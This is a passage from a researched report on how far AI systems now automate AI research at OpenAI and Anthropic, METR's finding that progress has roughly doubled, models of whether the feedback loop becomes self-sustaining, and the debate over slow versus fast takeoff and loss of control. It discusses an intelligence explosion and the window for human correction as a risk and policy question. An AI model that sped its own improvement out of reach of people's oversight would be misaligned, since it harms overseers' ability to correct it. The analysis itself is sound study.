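Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit would cover about a sixth of them. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, cumulative revenue would exceed the commitments within two years, before subtracting any other costs. The spending plans therefore rely on rapid growth lasting for some time.

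None of these figures is evidence that AI has raised economic output enough to pay for its own expansion. Customers can pay for AI with money they used to spend on other software or on wages, and investors can pay in advance. Both sources can grow much faster than the economy, but only for a few years. American spending on information-processing equipment was about $0.5 trillion in 2024, according to Trammell and Korinek, which is less than 2% of GDP. If it tripled every year, it would match all of 2024 GDP in under four years. Well before then, spending on compute could keep growing that fast only if AI were making the economy grow much faster.

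Money cannot speed up every step either. A data center needs a site, permits and an electricity supply, so a power shortage or opposition from local residents can delay a funded project. These obstacles have not stopped the world's stock of AI compute from doubling every seven months. Trammell and Korinek also don't expect natural resources to halt growth soon, since people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Slow construction would make each cycle of the economic loop take longer without necessarily weakening the loop, but a singularity within six years leaves time for very few rounds of building power plants and chip factories.

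## What was measured in 2026 about AI doing AI research

The growth models described so far assume a level of automation, often 100% of software research. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on the actual level. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now do much of the coding, debugging and monitoring at both companies, while people still make most decisions about what to study. It is harder to establish how much this speeds up AI progress, and the best estimate relies largely on evidence the public cannot see.

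### OpenAI's research intern

In September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is a much lower bar than the full automation in Forethought's simulations. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

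The intern often needs help. Over the six months to July, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed with no help at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that this rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The type of work matters at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models and serves them to users.

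These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not of all research. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. The rate would rise even if the agents had not improved if researchers learned which tasks agents do well, and it would understate any improvement if they began to delegate harder tasks.

Use of agents has also grown quickly. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, the figure rose from $7,000 to $23,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday in mid-August and 5.7 in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Like the hundredfold growth in coding's share of research compute that OpenAI reported in July, these figures measure effort rather than results, so an agent working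 all night on a bad idea raises all of them. Part of the increase in spending also came from a switch to more expensive models.

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company started counting in January 2025. But the company had many more chips by then, so the agents may explain only part of the increase.

### Code and judgment at Anthropic

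By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality.

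Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs have not become 52 times as fast.

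In another test, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. Experiments on small models are useful to automated researchers only if the results carry over to larger ones, and this result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

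Favaro and Clark also tried to measure research judgment. They took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, showed a model the work up to that point, and asked it what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% in April 2026.

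Favaro and Clark deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's staff. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because it compares models on the same moments, though Claude was still the judge.

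METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found larger weaknesses in judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing such tests is a normal part of AI research, and a model has no automatic way to check whether it has succeeded.

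AI is doing more of the research, though. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long people spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

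### Code, uplift and pace

Four quantities are easy to confuse. Task success is how often an agent completes its tasks, and code output is how much code it writes. Uplift is how much more useful work a researcher does with AI than without it. The pace of progress is how fast a company's models improve. Each can rise a great deal while the next rises much less.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated uplift from the eightfold increase in code output. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, applied standard economic models, and found an uplift of more than 2x in all of them. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Under a strict bottleneck, each result needs a fixed amount of both coding and other work. Researchers who once spent half their time coding could then only double their results, even if coding became instant, and they would have no reason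 to write more than twice as much code.

An eightfold increase would fit this strict bottleneck only if coding had once taken seven eighths of their time. Since that is unlikely for researchers, either the extra code can partly replace other work or much of the extra code has little value. One reader of Kwa's note said his team now tests many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before, which fits the second possibility.

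In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because earlier METR research showed that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a similar survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

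Experiments have not settled the matter either. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in early 2025. It started a larger study with newer tools that August, but its *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes the data from that study as an unreliable signal of the tools' current effect.

OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute. If a team's output were proportional to its size, the first figure would mean that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, much less than the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. Respondents may have assumed they could fall back on older agents, which would make 1.7 too low. Together, the two figures suggest that compute matters somewhat more than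 staff. If losing 30% of compute does as much damage as losing 40% of the people, compute has a weight of about 59% in the formula for research effort with a σ of 1. That is close to the two thirds that spending on training suggests.

Measurement is also difficult because AI changes which work a company does. In April Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a person four years. Without AI, nobody would have spent four years on it, so counting it as four years of additional research would exaggerate the benefit. For this reason, a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, called the share of work done by AI a relatively useless measure.

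### METR's finding that progress has doubled

The most direct measurement of the pace of progress comes from a small METR team that spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

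The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. The team tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

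The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Progress has also sped up before without much help from automated researchers. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, six months after the acceleration in Epoch AI's index, and new reasoning models probably caused both. A new training method could have the same effect in 2026, so a faster pace alone does not show that AI caused it. METR's attribution of the speedup to AI depends on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

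### How much uplift a doubled pace requires

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on this assessment. She notes that progress comes from growth in training compute as well as from better software. If AI speeds up only software progress, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better software in turn depends on both researchers' labor and experimental compute. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, software progress rises with the square root of labor. Allowing for some uncertainty in the software speedup required, Cotra estimates that researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive.

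She then raises this to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to living through ten days of work for every day that passes outside, which is worth far more than a team ten times as large.

The required uplift depends on σ. The next table assumes that software supplied half of past progress, that labor and experimental compute had equal weight, and that all of the acceleration comes from AI labor:

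| Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Uplift needed if σ is 1 | If σ is 0.7 | If σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 | 4.0 | 9 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 | 26 | impossible |

If AI accounts for only 80% of a doubling, the uplift needed is about 7-fold at a σ of 1 and 13-fold at a σ of 0.7, but a σ of 0.5 is still ruled out. METR's central estimate therefore counts against the strongest form of the argument from experimental compute. It also conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's estimate of a σ near zero for frontier experiments, which would rule out even the smallest acceleration in the table. But it is compatible with the σ of 0.7 that Epoch AI used in 2025, particularly if the staff's report of a 12-fold uplift is right. If the true pace is 1.4 times the old one, even a σ of 0.5 is possible.

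### Which results the skeptics expected

Nathan Lambert had argued that agents excel at improving a single number, and the 52-fold speed-up is a clear example. He also thought researchers would benefit a great deal from three or four agents but struggle to direct dozens. By October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak. Daniel Paleka predicted that companies would automate coding, debugging and monitoring well before research taste, and both companies' data closely match that prediction.

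Bottlenecks have appeared in the parts of research that AI has sped up least, as Amdahl's law implies. Anthropic's engineers now write code faster than colleagues can review it, and its employees have far more ideas than they can pursue. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other limits ease. In August it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to them fell by 59% in a week in the training and experiments it tracked. Researchers working on other models quickly took over enough chips to offset about 85% of that drop, as one would expect if chips were scarce.

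Skeptics did not predict how fast the acceleration would come. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expected independent work on long projects to be among the last abilities AI acquired, but agents now finish about a third of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. They also expected AI to take on more tasks mainly because companies kept adding chips, whereas METR found an acceleration that faster growth in training compute cannot explain. People who take the feedback loop seriously were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

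METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding contradicts the skeptics most directly, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### What companies do not publish

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The company's public and private accounts had already differed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research less than twofold. In a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate only slightly below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

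The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a factor of two. The company considers progress dramatically accelerated when its models' overall capabilities improve twice as fast as in any sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can say precisely when a company crosses such a threshold.

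OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for more disclosure. OpenAI wants a legal requirement for AI companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much research AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, points out that Anthropic singles out compute as one of the easiest inputs to verify, which could make it useful in any agreement to slow down.

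The two companies' figures are not currently comparable because OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all research and development work. A common list of tasks would help, and Epoch AI has proposed one that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments and models, analyzing results, and communicating them. OpenAI used the list to classify what its agents write. The amount grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total.

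Neither company has published a randomized test in which some research teams work without AI, or the number of near-frontier experiments each model required. A randomized test would measure how much AI helps without relying on researchers' impressions, and the number of experiments would help show whether experimental compute is becoming the limit. Companies could give the most sensitive figures to auditors or government officials instead of the public. OpenAI repeated its call for disclosure in November but gave no date for its own next update.

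## Two 2026 calculations of whether the feedback loop sustains itself

The pace of progress could double without the feedback loop sustaining itself. AI could speed up research once and leave it at the new pace, or each improvement could lead to a larger one. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 use the available figures to estimate which is more likely. Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger. Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, finds that recent trends put the loop almost exactly at the threshold, assuming neither experiments nor training runs slow it down.

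### A condition with three terms

Cunningham and colleagues follow an improvement once around the loop. Better software produces more capable models, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort improves the software again. Acceleration sustains itself if

r × (rise in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of software progress) > 1

Here r is the returns to research from the standard model, and a unit of software progress is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. Points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

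They set r at 1, their estimate for the leading AI companies. For the third term they use 6.5, the number of points models have typically gained from 2.7 times as much training compute. This assumes that more efficient software raises a model's score as much as more compute does, which may not hold if algorithms depend on scale.

The second term must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional point must raise research effort by about 15%. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With an r of 1, it also makes further ideas so much harder to find that research effort must double to keep up, which takes four or five increases of about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

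The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point when spread over the 16 points. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, a little over half of what the loop needs to sustain itself.

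The next table shows how much this depends on two of the inputs:

| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Rise per point | Product if r is 1 | Product if r is 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 12-fold | 17% | 1.01 | 2.12 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. In a May survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Uplift also measures only what people get done, but research effort includes experimental compute. If labor and experimental compute matter equally and σ is 1, a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, and the product falls to 0.28.

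If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, r is 2.1, and a genuine fourfold rise in research effort would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In a July note published by METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who helped write the paper, called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Company spending offers another way to estimate the second term. Older studies of the trade-off between better models and more computation imply that one more point has about the same effect as running 16% to 35% more AI researchers. How much that adds to total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running them. At 35%, the share would have to be about half for the loop to reach the threshold. At 16%, the loop would fall slightly short even if the entire budget went to running them.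 No company publishes the share, but it is probably no longer small, since OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

The 9% is also an average, and the most recent points may have added more. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Uplift may have tripled since the March survey, to the 12-fold figure that Cotra cites from informal staff reports. If it did, and research effort rose with it, the loop passed the threshold as long as the tripling took fewer than about seven points. That limit falls to four points if experimental compute makes up half of research effort. The reports are too informal to establish which side of the threshold Anthropic is on, but an average since early 2025 could miss a recent crossing.

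### Acceleration in some abilities only

The feedback loop requires models that are good at improving AI software, but they don't need to be good at law, medicine or running a business. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate even if broad ones do not.

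Software progress can accelerate while improvement in broad capabilities slows, if each software gain does less for broad capabilities than the last. For example, if each 1% gain in software efficiency raises the absolute pace of software improvement by 1.2%, software progress accelerates, because the pace rises faster than the level. But if the same 1% gain also weakens the effect of software on broad capabilities by 0.3%, the net figure for broad capabilities is 0.9%. This is below 1%, so broad capabilities keep improving, but at a falling rate.

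Training data could cause such a split. A program can check whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, so automated researchers can practice on millions of attempts, but nobody can check a business strategy that way. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and they expect it to include mathematics and most coding, where answers are also easy to verify. But a narrow system might invent a way for models to learn new skills from very little data while people are using them, and broad capabilities could then catch up quickly.

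The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic could be an acceleration of this kind. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica points out that it is unclear how far the finding applies to messier work. The Epoch index has the same weakness if its benchmarks mostly test such tasks.

A self-sustaining acceleration can also stop. AI may improve some parts of model training much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step ten times as efficient reduces total compute by 45%, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient overall. Even if the second step used no compute, training would be only twice as efficient. A 1% improvement in the second step makes training 0.5% more efficient at the start, but only 0.09% more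 efficient after the tenfold gain.

Some parts of training also have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, researchers can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in running and prompting models, where tests take little compute, and smaller ones in designing new architectures, where tests take a lot. A company could therefore measure a feedback loop well above the threshold during a burst of progress and still be close to the end of its acceleration.

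### The apple-picking model

AI agents may also run out of improvements they are able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, given time. Agents pick faster for the same money but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

q·e^(−a·x − b·y) + (1 − q)·e^(−b·y)

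where q is the share within the agents' reach, x is spending on agents, y is spending on people, and a and b are the rates at which they find apples. Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find those five times as fast as people do. The table compares the two, measuring the budget in units that set b at 1:

| Budget | Apples found by agents alone | Apples found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
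| 0.25 | 29% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 39% |
| 1 | 40% | 63% |
| 2 | 40% | 86% |

Agents do better than people on small budgets, but doubling the spending on them soon adds almost nothing. In this example, a company would do best to spend about the first 0.2 units on agents and the rest on people.

In the standard model, better AI permanently raises the speed of research. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents brings a burst of improvements, and then progress returns to the pace people can manage. The loop sustains itself only if the improvements one generation finds raise the next generation's reach by more than the last increase. That depends on how many easy improvements remain just above the agents' current reach.

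Evidence for the model comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes by early 2026. One human invention, a training method called Muon, reduced the time by 21% and has since spread to much larger models. Two contributions from AI systems, both standard programming optimizations, saved about 1.2% and 0.9%.

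In July, METR (2026) used the same contest to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which agents and people make equal gains. Interviews with two leading contestants suggested that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor. Agents matched people only up to budgets of $0 to $3,000, even when METR spent more than $10,000 in total. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were statistical noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 70% of them.

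The Decoder, a technology news site, compares these horizons with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest and notes that METR did not test the newest models. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's setup was wasteful, but cheaper runs would probably not have found larger improvements. The test also did not include people working with agents, which is how AI companies do most of their research. The results are therefore good evidence that running more copies of a mid-2026 model achieved little on its own, but not that AI helped researchers little.

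A year of faster progress at Anthropic does not refute the apple-picking model. When a company gets a better AI model every few months, separate bursts of progress can look like steady acceleration. Human discoveries can also make new easy improvements possible, which the apple-picking model leaves out. Researchers could distinguish separate bursts from steady acceleration by having one AI model work on the same problem for a long time and checking whether its progress stops.

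### Why Tadepalli requires two kinds of progress

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks, some of which AI can do while people must do the rest. AI can improve by learning to do more tasks, or by producing more with the same chips on the tasks it already does.

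With σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, at Tadepalli's value of 0.61, total research output compares with that of people alone as follows:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor equal to 10 times human labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | about 134,000 |

If AI can do half the tasks, research can go at most about six times as fast, however many AI workers there are. If AI labor stays at ten times human labor, research can go at most 11 times as fast, however many tasks AI can do, because the same workers have to cover more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both limits rise quickly enough.

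Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return to research that must exceed 1:

- efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research inputs
- capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research inputs)

Tadepalli defines efficiency as how much work AI does with a given amount of inference compute, whereas earlier estimates of r mostly concern the compute needed for training. This definition includes improvements in quality, so a model that writes better code with the same inference compute counts as more efficient, even though most people would call it more capable.

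### Turning time horizons into a share of tasks

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far it has automated each one, but it has released only the totals. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead.

He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. To estimate how much research time goes to long tasks, he uses METR's test suite, where the share of working time in tasks longer than T hours falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1.31) once T is above four. Doubling the horizon therefore automates about 60% of the work people still do. If people did half of the work before, they would do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

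The horizons of leading models have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth, on a logarithmic scale, to better software and the rest to more training compute. He counts only the software part. With research staff growing about 2.4-fold a year, the formula gives capability returns of 3.45.

This estimate is probably too high. The exponent comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. When Tadepalli includes every task over one hour, the exponent falls from 1.31 to 0.52, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead of 0.61 also lowers returns to about 1.4, and both changes together lower them to about 0.5. A single cutoff by task length also describes model performance poorly, since the success of OpenAI's agents depended at least as much on the type of work.

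As a rough check, Anthropic's totals show that the human-led share of its research and development fell from about 99% to 74% between February and August. At that rate the share would fall by about 44% in a year, whereas the time-horizon method implies a fall of about 92%. Putting the slower rate into Tadepalli's formula, with the same 46% for software, gives capability returns of about 0.8, which is below the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because companies need time to hand over tasks that AI can already do, and because Claude rated some of its own work. But it gives reason to doubt that the capability condition is met by as wide a margin as 3.45 implies.

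### Efficiency at the threshold

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year. That is barely faster than the growth in research staff, so efficiency returns are only 1.07. In the 2.5-fold estimate, Tadepalli gives half the weight to a study of how fast the cost of running open models has fallen at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, and a sixth to each of three studies of training.

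One of the three is the MIT experiments on scale. Tadepalli uses only their gains that do not depend on larger models, about 9% a year. If he had weighted all four studies equally, his estimate of efficiency returns would have been about 0.92 instead of 1.07, which is below the threshold. If he had counted experimental compute as a research input alongside staff, the estimate would have been 0.8.

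To allow for such uncertainties, Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions met | | | 49% |

Only the capability condition held in 37% of draws, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli does not treat the 49% of draws in which both held as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. That share depends on the ranges he chose, and he considers the data too noisy for a precise probability even if the model is right. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the tighter limit, which held in 80% of draws.

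He concludes from this that a government that wants to prevent an explosion could focus on slowing efficiency gains. Reducing efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough at the central estimate, but the reduction would have to be about 60% at the top of the interval. The 6% figure is therefore of little use as a policy target until someone measures efficiency better.

The model leaves out compute for experiments and training, the skeptics' two main bottlenecks. Its chips only run AI researchers. A draw that counts as an explosion therefore shows that AI labor could grow fast enough, but not that researchers could test their ideas or train the resulting models. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate for frontier experiments is correct, the acceleration would stop in every draw. Tadepalli says his model is a theory of AI labor, not a full account of compute.

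Other omissions make an explosion look less likely than it might be. The model always leaves some tasks to people, so it cannot describe fully automated research. If AI became far better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would represent this only as greater efficiency at one task. On the other hand, Tadepalli's explosions always reach infinity at a finite date, and the model omits the delay Ord emphasizes in each cycle.

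### Why the two results differ

Both papers examine whether software progress can accelerate without more chips or more human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues measure how strong the feedback loop has been since early 2025, when people still did most of the work. Tadepalli calculates what would eventually happen if the trends continued until AI did nearly all of it. The results are compatible because a loop that is too weak to sustain itself now could do so later.

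| | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | human researchers and all chips | human researchers and the chips that run AI researchers |
| Experimental compute | part of research effort, but its effect is not estimated separately | left out |
| Training compute | fixed, with algorithms assumed to help equally at any scale | left out, except to separate software's share of past progress |
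| Central result | 0.56, against a threshold of 1 | 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, each against a threshold of 1 |
| Weakest inputs | how much better models add to research effort | growth of efficiency, and how research time divides between short and long tasks |

The two calculations also need different data. Cunningham and colleagues' result would change most with a reliable measurement of how much each point of capability adds to research effort. A company could measure this by giving a new model to randomly chosen research teams a few weeks before the others and comparing how much each group achieves. Repeating this with every release would show whether the return per point is approaching 15%.

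For Tadepalli, the most useful figure is the yearly fall in the computation needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Both conditions held in none of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. AI companies could calculate the figure by running successive models on the same tasks and recording the computation each used.

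## Whether slower feedback would make loss of control gradual and visible

Suppose the skeptics are right, and scarce chips, slow experiments or weak links keep the feedback loop in AI research from running away. It is tempting to infer that people would then be much safer. The inference has four steps:

1. Bottlenecks slow the feedback loop.
2. Slower progress gives AI time to spread through the economy before it becomes far more capable.
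3. People notice the change.
4. They have time to correct what goes wrong.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's prediction of a "diffuse and salient" takeoff covers the first three steps. The fourth is a separate claim about institutions, and the growth models in this debate do not address it.

### The dispute over takeoff speed

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated much of this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project might improve its own system so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world before anyone could respond. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements, which firms would sell to one another or copy, so that no project would get far ahead. He still thought change could be fast, with a world economy run by machines doubling every week to every month.

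The best-known statement of the gradual view is "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. Christiano argued that developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so a system that is superb at improving AI will follow one that is slightly worse at it and already in use. Weaker systems would therefore transform the world first.

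Believers in a fast takeoff pointed to human evolution. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have built an industrial civilization. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies select for usefulness at every step.

AI research in 2026 looks much as Christiano expected. AI took over coding, debugging and monitoring piece by piece, rather than all through a single model. He expected a gradual takeoff to give governments time to respond and researchers time to try different approaches to safety, but he did not conclude that it would be safe. He thought the whole process would last only a few years and that people could easily fail unless they prepared in advance.

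Slow technical progress may also stay hidden in the statistic that Christiano chose. As *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, AI could be a small but fast-growing part of the economy that barely affects total output until shortly before it dominates. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output today and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year:

| World economic growth | AI's part triples every year | AI's part quadruples every year |
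|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5% | 6% |
| Year 2 | 9% | 14% |
| Year 3 | 19% | 42% |
| Year 4 | 42% | 113% |
| Year 5 | 86% | 210% |

The takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition if AI's part triples and fast if it quadruples. Even in the slow case, growth rises within two years from a rate the world economy has reached before to one it has never approached, so anyone relying on economic growth as a warning would have little time left.

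### The case that slow change is safer

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the most developed case for optimism. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world through ordinary economic processes. They argue that AI is a normal technology today, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it as one.

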